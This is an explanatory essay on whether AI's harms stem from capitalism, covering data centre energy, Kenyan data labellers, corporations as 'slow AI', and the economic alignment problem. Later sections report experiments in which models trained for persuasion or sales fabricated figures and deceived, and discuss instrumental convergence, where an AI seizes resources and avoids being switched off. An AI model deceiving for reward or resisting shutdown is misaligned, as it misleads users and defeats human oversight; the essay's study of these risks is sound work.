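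A data centre can raise its neighbours' bills where electricity is scarce, because the grid then needs more power plants and lines. If the grid has spare capacity, a data centre can lower bills by paying part of the fixed costs. Regulators can also decide how much of an upgrade the data centre must pay for.

Water use is harder to estimate. *AI as the Logic of Capitalist Domination* (Afary, 2026) repeats an estimate from *Atlas of AI* that a single data centre uses 1.7 million gallons a day. That figure matches an early forecast for a Utah centre that the National Security Agency built for surveillance, years before ChatGPT. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or about 47 million gallons a day. US public water systems supply nearly 40 billion gallons a day, so the national share is tiny, but one large data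 centre could still strain the water supply of a dry county. Cooling servers with less water usually takes more electricity.

### Why efficiency has not cut the electricity bill

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, a rate the IEA calls unprecedented in energy history. Yet the world's data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50% more.

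Economists have a name for part of what is going on. When something becomes cheaper to do, people do more of it, and the extra use eats into the saving. This is the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when better steam engines were increasing Britain's appetite for coal. Total energy is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks, so the total rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than efficiency does. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

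| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per task | 10 units | 1 unit |
| Number of tasks | 100 | 1,500 |
| Total energy | 1,000 units | 1,500 units |

Energy per task falls tenfold, use grows fifteenfold, and total energy use rises by half.

The measured figures for 2025 look similar. If each task took a tenth of the energy it used to and AI data centres still used 50% more energy overall, they must have done the equivalent of about fifteen times as many of the old tasks. The number of users only tripled, so most of the growth probably came from heavier use per person. People have moved from short written answers to video, long reasoning and agents, which the IEA estimates can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. This calculation is rough because the same data centres also train new models, and nobody has complete statistics on how much people use AI.

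Rebound covers only the extra use caused by lower costs, so it doesn't account for all of the growth. Many people started using AI because it had become more useful, and would have done so without the energy savings. Still, a company that measures success by revenue has no reason to stop growing once it has saved some electricity, which is one reason post-growth economists doubt that efficiency alone can protect the environment.

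Data centres' electricity use and emissions are large but not overwhelming. The IEA projects that their electricity use will grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's total. It expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would be about 2% of the electricity sector's total. Known uses of AI in industry and elsewhere could save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, nearly four times what data centres are projected to use in 2030. But those savings depend on companies adopting the tools, and rebound could reduce them.

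Schön, Hoffmann and Becker report in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more renewable power. They argue that environmental harm falls mostly on marginalised communities while a few rich companies collect the benefits. They reviewed existing literature and used six interviews as illustration, so their study is better evidence that this imbalance exists than of how large it is.

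### Other people's words

Chatbots learn language from books, news sites and forum posts, mostly without the writers' permission. Some critics call this theft. In June 2025, an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train a model on books it had bought, but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book.

Most people whose writing was used to train chatbots have received no money for it. But they still have their writing, and many use a chatbot for free, so it isn't obvious that they get little in return. A translator whose customers now use a chatbot instead has a much stronger claim to be worse off.

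### The people who label the data

AI models also depend on people to label which answers are good and which are vile. Kenyan workers labelled violent and abusive text so that ChatGPT would learn to avoid it. Many of them worked for Sama, an outsourcing company that advertises itself as a responsible employer. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that grades employers, found that Sama's lowest salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, or about $1.22 an hour for a 45-hour week. That is above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of a living wage, partly because Sama's own estimate left out food for workers' dependants.

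Voluntary pressure on Sama has had mixed results. In 2023 the company invited Fairwork's researchers in and at first scored zero out of ten. Its score rose to five after it promised 24 changes. Two years later Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of the promises, and the score fell to three. Sama had meanwhile raised salary floors and started counting compulsory meetings as paid time. Fairwork may withhold a point because it lacks evidence, not because workers were mistreated, but Sama had also refused the researchers access to its sites.

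Other data workers have no salary. One Kenyan who joined the platform Remotasks in 2020 earned $10 to $20 an hour at first, until more people signed up and the pay per project fell, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), a later survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, found that they earned an average of about $200 a month from their main employer or platform. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover both living costs and the costs of self-employment. The sample was small and voluntary, and workers answered during a wave of layoffs, so the results may be more negative than usual.

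Richer companies can evidently afford to pay labellers more. Anthropic told AFP (2025) that it requires its subcontractors to pay them at least $16 an hour, about thirteen times Sama's minimum. The two rates are probably for different work in different countries, but paying even a quarter of the higher rate in Nairobi would greatly improve workers' lives.

Yet those layoffs were a disaster for the more than 1,000 Kenyans who lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama. The economist Joan Robinson said that being exploited by capitalists is miserable, but much less so than not being exploited at all. Some good evidence supports her. Before the chatbot boom, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a randomised trial in Nairobi and found that people to whom Sama offered training and a job referral later earned more than a comparison group. *The digital labour of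 artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) describes how data workers in Argentina can gain by changing their foreign earnings on the informal currency market. A job can be much better than the alternatives and still pay the worker very little of the value she creates.

### How colonial is it?

Nick Couldry, a sociologist of media, and Ulises Mejias, who studies communication, think companies' collection of personal data is colonialism. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they insist that they don't mean this as a metaphor. They define colonialism by what it did over the centuries, which was to seize resources and make the seizure seem normal, giving capitalism a new basis for growth. European empires seized land that they declared ownerless, and companies now record people's friendships, journeys and working hours as if these were "just there" for the taking. Couldry and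 Mejias think reforming a few rogue firms would leave this system of extraction in place.

Some of this fits the supply chain very well. Kenyans do work that the industry can't do without, for a tiny share of what it earns. Decisions made on another continent can ruin them, as when Remotasks suddenly cut off its Kenyan labellers in March 2024. The workers say the platform owed them wages, which its parent company denies, according to AFP. The geography is familiar too, since most data work from Latin America goes to the United States and Europe. But *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* also records Venezuelans working for Russian clients, which colonial history doesn't explain.

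The comparison fails on the use of force. In colonial Kenya an African man had to carry a pass recording his employment, and leaving his employer without permission was a crime. In King Leopold's Congo, agents took hostages and soldiers cut off hands to enforce rubber quotas. A data labeller can resign, and workers have sued Meta and Sama in the courts of an independent country. Fairwork notes that workers at some outsourcing companies have alleged conditions close to forced labour, but those would be crimes, whereas colonial governments organised forced labour themselves.

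Two scholars of Latin American media, Segura and Waisbord, made this objection and proposed "data extractivism" as a more accurate term. In a later article, Couldry and Mejias replied that colonial methods always varied, and that colonisers came to rely less on violence and more on law and supposedly scientific classification. That is true, but colonial law worked because soldiers could enforce it. If colonialism means any vast taking of resources that comes to seem normal, the word also covers the enclosure of English common land and no longer identifies what was worst about empire.

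Data also differs from land. When a company copies a person's messages, that person still has them, whereas a farmer who loses her field can no longer farm it. Arun, who admires the theory, suggests a better comparison. She likens the harm that data can do to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. The residents still have the sea, but a town built to someone else's idea makes their old way of life impossible. A health system whose records had no category for a patient's condition would do similar harm.

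Other critics want more historical detail. The media scholar Halpern accepts that colonial habits still shape data systems but warns against broad analogies between empires and platforms. She asks researchers to trace particular colonial practices into the present instead. *Decolonising “Data Colonialism” Propositions for Investigating the Realpolitik of Today’s Networked Ecology* argues that China is a difficult case for such analogies. Foreign powers once forced it to open its ports, and it now has some of the largest data companies in the world.

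The choice of word affects the choice of remedy. The remedy for conquest was independence, which Kenya has had since 1963. Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, blames African governments as well as foreign companies. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she compares educated workers to a cake that these governments hand over without fighting for workers' rights. Kenya's parliament has considered a bill that could limit outsourcing companies' liability for abuses. An international agreement would make it harder for companies to play countries off against each other, and the International Labour Organization adopted one in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work, including pay, safety and management by algorithm. It will bind only the countries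 that ratify it, and according to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*, it covers data work as well as taxi and delivery apps.

### The same values without AI

The mines would still exist without machine learning, and so would cheap outsourced office work, since call centres and data-entry firms came before chatbots. Extraction for new technology also predates AI. In the nineteenth century, telegraph companies insulated undersea cables with gutta-percha, a latex from South-East Asian trees. Collectors felled whole trees to get it, and within a few decades they had stripped the trees from much of the region.

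The older pattern is just as clear at the far end of the supply chain, where companies and governments use AI on people. *Atlas of AI* describes Amazon warehouses where workers must keep up a set "picking rate", and traces this practice back through Henry Ford's assembly line to Frederick Taylor, who timed workers with a stopwatch. By Afary's account, the book treats the intensity of the surveillance as the new part. Scanners can time every worker all day, which Taylor could not do.

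Software now supervises many of the Kenyans who moderate content for technology companies, scoring them on tasks per hour, decision speed and idle time. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* reports that employers can place workers "on the bench", suspending them without pay while they stay on call. Victorian dockers faced similar insecurity, waiting at the gates each morning in the hope that a foreman would pick them, but those who weren't picked could at least look for other work that day.

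Governments have also mistreated people with computer systems that didn't use AI. From 2015 Australia ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, that averaged welfare recipients' yearly income over fortnights and billed them for the apparent overpayments. The sums were often wrong, because people with irregular work don't earn the average every fortnight. The government used this simple calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. The AI Now Institute acknowledges that older automated systems for banking, hiring and criminal justice show the same dynamics, and it notes that immigration authorities routinely broke legal norms "even before AI is in the mix".

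But the report also argues that AI brings "new dynamics and accelerants", and Robodebt helps show why. Once lawyers learned how the scheme worked, anyone with a calculator could see the mistake. A model with billions of adjustable numbers has no simple calculation to check, so a person it wrongly marks as a fraud may find it much harder to prove the error. The AI Now Institute adds that people may accept the verdict of an "intelligent" system as what they deserve.

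Electricity use is another harm that has grown with AI, since data centres built for AI are growing much faster than other data centres. The sharpest change is that the people whose work the industry takes have less bargaining power. Planters needed labourers again the following year, and factory owners who moved production abroad still needed people there to sew. Those workers could strike, and sometimes they won. An AI company can train a model on the work of translators, illustrators or labellers and then sell a product that does their job. Profit-seeking, which is much older than AI, explains why a company would want to do this, but without AI it could not have done it to so many professions at once.

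## Is fear of AI really fear of capitalism?

Profit-seeking might explain the fear of AI as well as some of AI's harms. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, published in December 2017, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that technologists who fear a machine far cleverer than any human are really picturing their own companies. Economists have since developed a similar idea into a larger theory, and computer scientists have tested part of it in experiments.

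### Strawberry fields

Chiang starts with a story Elon Musk told Vanity Fair that year. An AI built to pick strawberries redesigns itself to pick more of them, and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the planet in strawberry fields. It does this without malice, because people are in the way.

Most people find this absurd, and Chiang wondered why so many technologists do not. He says nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like, so it might just as well be a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems too abstract for us to follow. Technologists imagine something that grows exponentially, wipes out its rivals and ignores the damage. Every startup hopes to do this, so Chiang thinks technologists took the picture from their own industry.

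Chiang then discusses insight, psychologists' term for the ability to recognise one's own condition. The strawberry AI can outwit humanity, but it never considers whether its project is a good idea, which nearly any adult would do. He found this odd until he noticed that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them can reflect, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it and pushes them to replace their own idea of what is good with "whatever the market decides". Uber, for example, wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

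Chiang thought that governments have to oversee corporations because corporations lack insight, and that governments had barely tried to do this on the internet. He found it ironic that people were planning "friendly" AI with goals that matched humanity's when society had done nothing to align Facebook's goals with the public good.

Chiang thinks the fear of AI is sincere, but that it comes from people who can't see moderation as a virtue and have made "a devil in their own image". He considers the theory that technology companies spread the fear to distract people from what they do with personal data. He rejects it because Mark Zuckerberg would then have been the loudest alarmist, when he was in fact quite complacent. Chiang wants companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, but he doesn't ask them to give it up.

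### Companies as slow AI

Charles Stross, another science-fiction writer, made a related argument that month in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". The law treats a corporation as an artificial person. It has goals, can outlive its founders, and can replace any of its human parts, including the chief executive. Boing Boing (2017), a technology and culture blog, put the two writers' arguments side by side within days.

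Stross compares companies to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. Companies have different overt goals, such as making cars or beer, but in Stross's account they all share the implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company without it goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Companies usually earn revenue by selling their products, but sometimes they find it easier to change their surroundings to bring in money. Carmakers, for example, lobbied for laws that favoured cars, and towns spread out until people needed a car to get around. Together with oil companies, road builders and insurers, carmakers form a system whose side effects include about 1.25 million road deaths a year.

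Stross's version is more useful than Chiang's because it includes a remedy, regulation, and the ways regulation fails. In the 1930s, brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra, and cars are much safer now because governments required them to be. But regulators often come from the industry they regulate and go on serving it. They also act too late. The European Union's rule about website cookies arrived in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track their visitors, and Uber had been operating for eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

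Stross dismisses the coming of self-improving, human-like AI as a religious story told in technical terms. But he also says that true AIs would be even harder for the law to control than companies, because the AIs would change too fast for any human procedure to keep up. So even in his view, AI would not be just another kind of corporation.

### A likeness is not a refutation

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He accepts Chiang's comparison. Evolution favours whatever reproduces, capitalism whatever makes money, and politics whatever wins elections, and all three override much that people care about. Facebook's staff, for example, know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

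Alexander rejects the conclusion that fears of AI are therefore silly. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but nobody infers from this that they will never exist. If anything, the likeness between companies and AI supports the fears. Companies consist of people with consciences, and they still do harm when they pursue a single measure. A machine that pursued a single measure with no people inside it could be much worse.

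Alexander also objects to Chiang's psychological explanation for the fear of AI. He is reluctant to tell a patient that she is projecting her feelings onto someone else, because he has seen how it goes wrong. A woman says her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist decides she secretly hates them herself, and then the husband turns out to be abusing them. Alexander also thinks such explanations are too easy to produce, and makes up one in which physicists believe in black holes because superstar scientists suck up all the university's money. He also points out that the fear didn't start in Silicon Valley. Bostrom was at Oxford, and Stephen Hawking endorsed the concern before the technology billionaires did.

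All this is right, but the origin of a belief can still matter. Suppose the police show a witness only one photograph, and he picks out the suspect in it. Learning this doesn't tell a juror whether the suspect is guilty, but she should stop relying on the witness. Similarly, if the only reason to expect an AI to seize everything were that it seemed natural to Elon Musk, Chiang would have removed that reason.

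Another reason to fear AI doesn't depend on who believes it. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue both, whatever its final goal was. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It applies even to Chiang's mathematician. As one of Alexander's commenters remarked, a sufficiently powerful machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them by turning everybody's atoms into extra computing hardware.

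Insight wouldn't necessarily help either. People know that evolution gave them a sex drive because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. Likewise, an AI could understand exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue something else. This possibility doesn't show that real systems will have such goals, but Chiang's essay gives no reason to rule it out.

Several readers thought Alexander had missed the point. One wrote that Chiang's argument "is really about capitalism, not AI". On this reading, Chiang shows that the billionaires' description of a monster fits their own companies, and his argument doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Much of the essay does argue this. But Chiang also wrote that the fears needn't reflect a real threat, and he pointed to how clumsy robots are as a reason to stay calm. He later argued in the New Yorker that an "intelligence explosion", in which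 programs design ever better programs, is implausible, as Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. So he was arguing about both capitalism and AI, and his criticism of the companies could be right even if he was wrong about AI.

He also told readers to worry about Google's hold over online business rather than its AI laboratory, DeepMind. That choice makes much less sense now that the same companies compete to sell AI.

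### How a company differs from an AI system

Calling both of them "optimisers" hides some differences that matter for safety.

| | Corporation | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what does the work | People, who can object, leak, strike or resign | Software, with people supervising some of it or none |
| Speed | Hiring, meetings and building take months or years | Many tasks take minutes |
| Copying | A new branch needs new staff and premises | Anyone with the model's files and enough chips can run another copy |
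| Goals | Revenue, plus the aims of owners, managers and staff | Whatever training has reinforced, which developers cannot simply read off |
| Legal limits | Courts can fine it, break it up or jail its directors | The law acts on the people and companies that develop or use it |

A company's reliance on people probably matters most. A company that set out to cover the world in strawberries would need the cooperation of drivers, accountants and engineers, who would themselves need somewhere to live. This check is weak. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer for decades, although insiders did eventually leak the documents.

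Copying can help with safety, because a developer can correct every copy of a model at once, whereas a company has to retrain its staff one by one. But any fault the developer misses will be in every copy too.

These differences shrink when a company automates. Stross observed that a corporation keeps each employee only as long as software can't do the job more efficiently. As employees are replaced, the company gains the speed of software and loses people who might have refused an order. Anyone who fears what corporations do now also has good reason to fear what they could do with AI, so the two fears are compatible.

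### The economic alignment problem

The fullest attempt to join the two fears is *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that people who want to align AI with human values must first align the economy with them. The paper draws on post-growth economics, whose supporters oppose pursuing growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as a goal for rich countries. They say that economic activity is tightly tied to energy and material use, and that more income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met.

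O'Neill and colleagues argue, roughly, that the present economy pursues growth even where growth harms people and the environment. They say the companies that develop AI are in an arms race for profit, data and market dominance, which rewards speed over safety, so AI from these companies will tend to serve growth too. They then go much further, claiming that developing human-level AI in this economy would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal", and that a superintelligent system with this goal might treat human beings as resources for its own expansion.

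Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the Financial Times in 2025 that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he said. He was talking about jobs and money, but he has also warned for years that people may lose control of AI. Unlike the mass unemployment and soaring profits he described, loss of control doesn't require owners who keep the profits, and it could just as well start in a government laboratory.

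O'Neill and colleagues have several proposals.

**Satisficing** means getting enough of several things instead of the most of one thing. Their guide is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram whose inner ring marks the least that people need and whose outer ring marks the most that the planet can bear. They think an AI told to get humanity into the space between the rings would be less likely to run amok than one told to maximise GDP.

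An AI with a modest goal may still behave in extreme ways. If its only task were to make exactly a hundred paperclips, it might keep seizing equipment to check its count, since it could always be slightly more certain. O'Neill and colleagues anticipate part of this problem by defining satisficing as meeting many thresholds together without pushing any single objective to an extreme. But somebody still has to get the AI to adopt that aim rather than one that only resembles it in training, which is the original alignment problem.

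**Resource caps** would limit the energy that data centres use, or give developers a fixed "compute budget". This idea is stronger because extra use can't push the total above an enforced cap, whereas it has so far cancelled out efficiency savings, as the electricity figures for 2025 showed. A limit on computing power would probably also slow the development of dangerous capabilities, so people who don't care about growth either way might support it.

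**Treating AI as a commons** means that the people it affects would help govern it, at levels from the local to the global. The idea draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities jointly manage fisheries and forests. O'Neill and colleagues propose turning the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or setting up an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. However, it is much harder to see who is running a copied model than who is taking too many fish. Non-profits also have a poor record in AI. OpenAI began as one in 2015 and within a few years was raising billions from investors, because it couldn't otherwise pay for the computers it wanted. An international laboratory would avoid that pressure if governments could agree to prevent rivals to it.

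They also want developers to favour AI that people use as a tool over agents that make decisions for them. These are the economists who blame the growth economy most directly, but they also accept that AI has dangers of its own. They say that AI can act without human intervention, that no earlier technology could speed up its own development, and that AI could be a greater danger to humanity's existence than climate change.

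### From a growth economy to a growth-seeking AI

The main step in their argument doesn't hold as it stands. Developers train language models to predict text and please graders, not to raise GDP. Products also don't generally take on the goal of the economy that made them. A watch made for profit is still designed to tell the time. Similarly, some of the millions of children educated in capitalist countries have become Marxists.

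A country that had given up on growth, or even a society of saints, could still lose control of an AI. Models have also misbehaved in tests that involved no market.

A weaker version is much more plausible. A company needs revenue, so it trains its model on a score that tracks revenue, such as how many customers buy. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour that nobody asked for. Rivals competing for the same customers do the same. In this version, the economy influences which score developers choose and how much they hurry, but it doesn't give the model the economy's own goal. Researchers can test the training step by rewarding a model for sales and observing what else changes.

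### Moloch's Bargain

Two Stanford researchers did so in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, October 2025). They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each with about eight billion adjustable numbers. The title comes from a 2014 essay by Alexander, Chiang's critic. He used Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, as a name for competition that makes everyone give up something they value. Other writers call this a multipolar trap.

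The models wrote sales pitches based on Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign speeches based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source in all three tasks.

The model wrote two versions of its text for each product, candidate or article. Twenty simulated people each commented on both and chose one. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated all twenty from short biographies, including those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor who hated being typecast. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the version that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Neither method rewarded or punished truthfulness.

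The models were then tested on new material, with 1,024 items for each job. Training made them slightly more persuasive. The trained versions won between about 50% and 57.5% of contests against the untrained versions, where 50% would mean no improvement.

A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for bad behaviour, and the table gives the percentage it flagged. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for training on the winning messages alone, and the second is for training on the audience's comments as well.

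| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 / 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 / 2.60 |
| Made-up figures in campaign speeches | 5.70 | 6.97 / 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 / 6.41 |
| Populist language in campaign speeches | 26.69 | 30.01 / 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 / 24.97 |
| Made-up figures in social media posts | 1.66 | 3.97 / 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 / 5.53 |
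| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 / 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 / 1.37 |

Bad behaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. In a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, a trained model raised the death toll from the article's 78 to 80. A trained model also described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

The large exception is Llama, whose rate of made-up figures in social media posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the fuller training, although its posts became more popular. So competition for an audience doesn't always increase fabrication, even in this experiment.

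The percentages in the paper sound more alarming than the rates. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance. Qwen's share of sales rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The rise in Qwen's made-up figures on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, although the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen.

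The definition of bad behaviour also matters. The disinformation check flagged any number that wasn't in the source, so it would flag even a true figure that the model knew. The populism check looked for phrases such as "fight for the people", which human candidates often use too.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described only by age, sex, income, education and type of home area. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales rose again, but made-up figures in campaign speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. They also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This shows that the persuasiveness carried over to humans, but not that the dishonesty would be profitable, since the participants only read the pitches and never received a product that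 didn't match its description. El and Zou note that real users know things about the world and can penalise fabrications.

### Later experiments

The closest later test, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), found a much bigger effect. It used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one the juror. The prosecutor could use only the evidence on a fixed list, so invented evidence was easy to spot. The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's belief in guilt from start to finish, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

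After 100 rounds of training, the prosecutor could take a stubborn juror from 10% sure of guilt to about 96%. Before training, it reached between 47% and 59%, depending on model size. Its fabricated claims also rose from about one per trial to more than six. The fabrication carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which the model had never trained on. Not all of this was lying in the ordinary sense, because the models often failed to recognise particular fabrications as false when Wei and colleagues asked about them. This failure got worse as training went on.

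*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports a similar result for haggling. A Qwen model trained to get the best price it could became better at bargaining but less honest. When buyer and seller were trained together, the total gain from trade fell because more negotiations ended without a deal. Five models tested without this training, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, also misled the other party when they had private information, but they got worse prices than the party they were misleading.

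Two other experiments suggest that the link between lying and winning is weak. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents competed in bidding contests. The better performers won 80% of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception. When the instructions allowed it, they deceived far more often but won only 66% of the time. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one model deceived in 21% of cases at first, in 23–25% after training for business goals, and in 17–18% after training for honesty. The paper presents those differences as a hint, not a confirmed replication.

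These results make it quite likely that rewarding a model only for persuasion or profit will often make it less honest. The size of the effect varies widely, from a few extra dishonest pitches in a thousand to several made-up claims in every trial. Most of the models trained this way were small, so the results are a poor guide to how much a leading company's products would change with the same rewards.

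### A reward is not an economic system

None of these experiments compares capitalism with another system. They change what a model gets rewarded for, and several of the rewards have nothing to do with profit. Votes matter in any democracy, capitalist or not. Some of the most dramatic dishonesty came from the prosecutor at the Old Bailey, who wasn't selling anything.

People have also gamed targets without capitalism. Nikita Khrushchev complained that Soviet factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because the plan measured their output in tonnes. The common factor is a reward based on a measure that leaves out something people care about, such as honesty or whether a ceiling can hold the chandelier.

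O'Neill and colleagues could answer that capitalism supplies more of these rewards than other systems do, and that any company that ignores them loses out. A firm with an honest salesbot could lose its customers to a firm with a dishonest one. This may well be true, but the evidence for it would have to come from the history of actual economies, not from training an eight-billion-parameter model.

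The experiments suggest remedies closer to Chiang's mild ending than to a change of economic system. Wei and colleagues found that honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the training didn't reward them over dishonest ones. When the researchers told the model which methods were acceptable, showed it some honest examples and stopped rewarding dishonest methods, it balanced persuasion and honesty much better. In simulated markets where sellers know more than buyers, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that AI sellers cheated less when instructed to have some concern for others, though they didn't set better prices. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) examines reputation penalties that a marketplace operator could impose on sellers without changing the models.

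All of these changes could happen inside a market economy, if companies chose to adopt them or were made to. American law already forbids deceptive selling, and El and Zou based their test for misrepresentation on it. Companies can also set their own limits, though they do so unevenly. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models to write more successful campaign speeches, the company's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it allowed them to train the same model to sell electronics and collect likes.

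## Do AI and other global risks share one underlying cause?

If Soviet factories gamed their targets as readily as American companies do, the problem may go deeper than any one economic system. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes and lectures on global risks, thinks it does. He argues that AI, nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and ecological collapse all come from the same few causes, so a civilisation that deals with them one at a time will eventually fail to prevent one. He and others call this situation the metacrisis.

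The word "metacrisis" predates Schmachtenberger's use of it. Jonah Wilberg's essay *Metacrisis* traces it to two scholars who argued in 2011 that the financial, energy and climate crises had a common origin in how society organises innovation. Wilberg divides later writers into those who think the causes are mainly cultural and psychological and those who think incentives are the main cause. Schmachtenberger puts incentives first, although he also talks a lot about wisdom.

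### Power without wisdom

Schmachtenberger calls the shared causes "generator functions", meaning patterns that keep producing new dangers. *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, on his website Civilization Emerging, names two and describes all man-made catastrophic risks as their "symptoms".

One proposed cause is rivalry combined with fast-improving technology. When one side's gain is the other's loss, both have a reason to use the strongest tools they can get. The losers were a neighbouring tribe when those tools were spears, but everybody could lose if they are nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. In *Transcript of Episode 7* of the Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger says that the change in scale has become "a change in kind".

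The other is fragility. A power grid doesn't repair itself the way a forest grows back after a fire. People also take materials from nature faster than it can replace them, and leave waste faster than nature can absorb it. Schmachtenberger thinks earlier civilisations failed in a similar way, but their failures were local, and ours would be global.

Schmachtenberger sees a mismatch underneath both. Science has taught people a great deal about how to cause things, but they have no equally good theory of what to choose, so by default they ask how to win. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), a conversation with the podcaster Nate Hagens, he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and wisdom as noticing what a goal leaves out. For example, an agency judged by how many hungry people it feeds could meet its target while ruining the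 soil, even if nobody in it was wicked.

Schmachtenberger uses the plough to illustrate the role of rivalry. In his example, a people who hunt buffalo and believe in the buffalo's spirit may refuse to castrate the animal, yoke it and whip it across a field all day. Neighbours without this scruple grow more food, raise more children and get through bad years better, so eventually the others must take up the plough or lose their land. He calls such a technology "obligate". He admits that it didn't happen exactly like this anywhere, but the example shows how rivalry alone could create the pressure that Ellul described.

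### An accelerant of other risks

Schmachtenberger sets AI apart from the other risks in this theory, calling it "an accelerant to all of them." AI can help to design viruses, drones, propaganda and the chips for better AI, whereas a nuclear weapon doesn't make its owner any better at engineering viruses. For example, a program that searches for medicines can also search for poisons.

He is talking there about AI that people use for their own purposes. Later in the conversation he says that a fully autonomous system that had its own goals and that nobody could switch off would be a separate risk. So even the best-known advocate of a common cause partly accepts the view that AI poses a distinct risk.

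The word "accelerant" also suggests that AI speeds up only harm. Schmachtenberger acknowledges that AI may help to cure cancers and improve clean energy, and says that a parent whose daughter was dying of cancer would find arguments for slowing it down cruel. He worries that people build the useful thing first and only later discover what else it can do. Those who focus on the opportunities reach the market early and gain money and influence, while those who study the dangers "run tiny nonprofits that nobody listens to". This describes many industries fairly, but it doesn't show that AI will help attackers more than defenders. Whether it does probably varies by field.

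### Why this is not just anti-capitalism

Many anti-capitalists would agree with most of this, but Schmachtenberger says that environmental harm and the pursuit of narrow goals also "happened in communism, happened under feudalism". Hagens thinks the root problem is an economy that has to grow. Schmachtenberger replies that growth results from groups pursuing their own goals. A company wants profit, a ministry wants a bigger budget and an army wants security. Each gain makes somebody else less secure, so the others have to respond, and the whole system can grow without anyone wanting it to.

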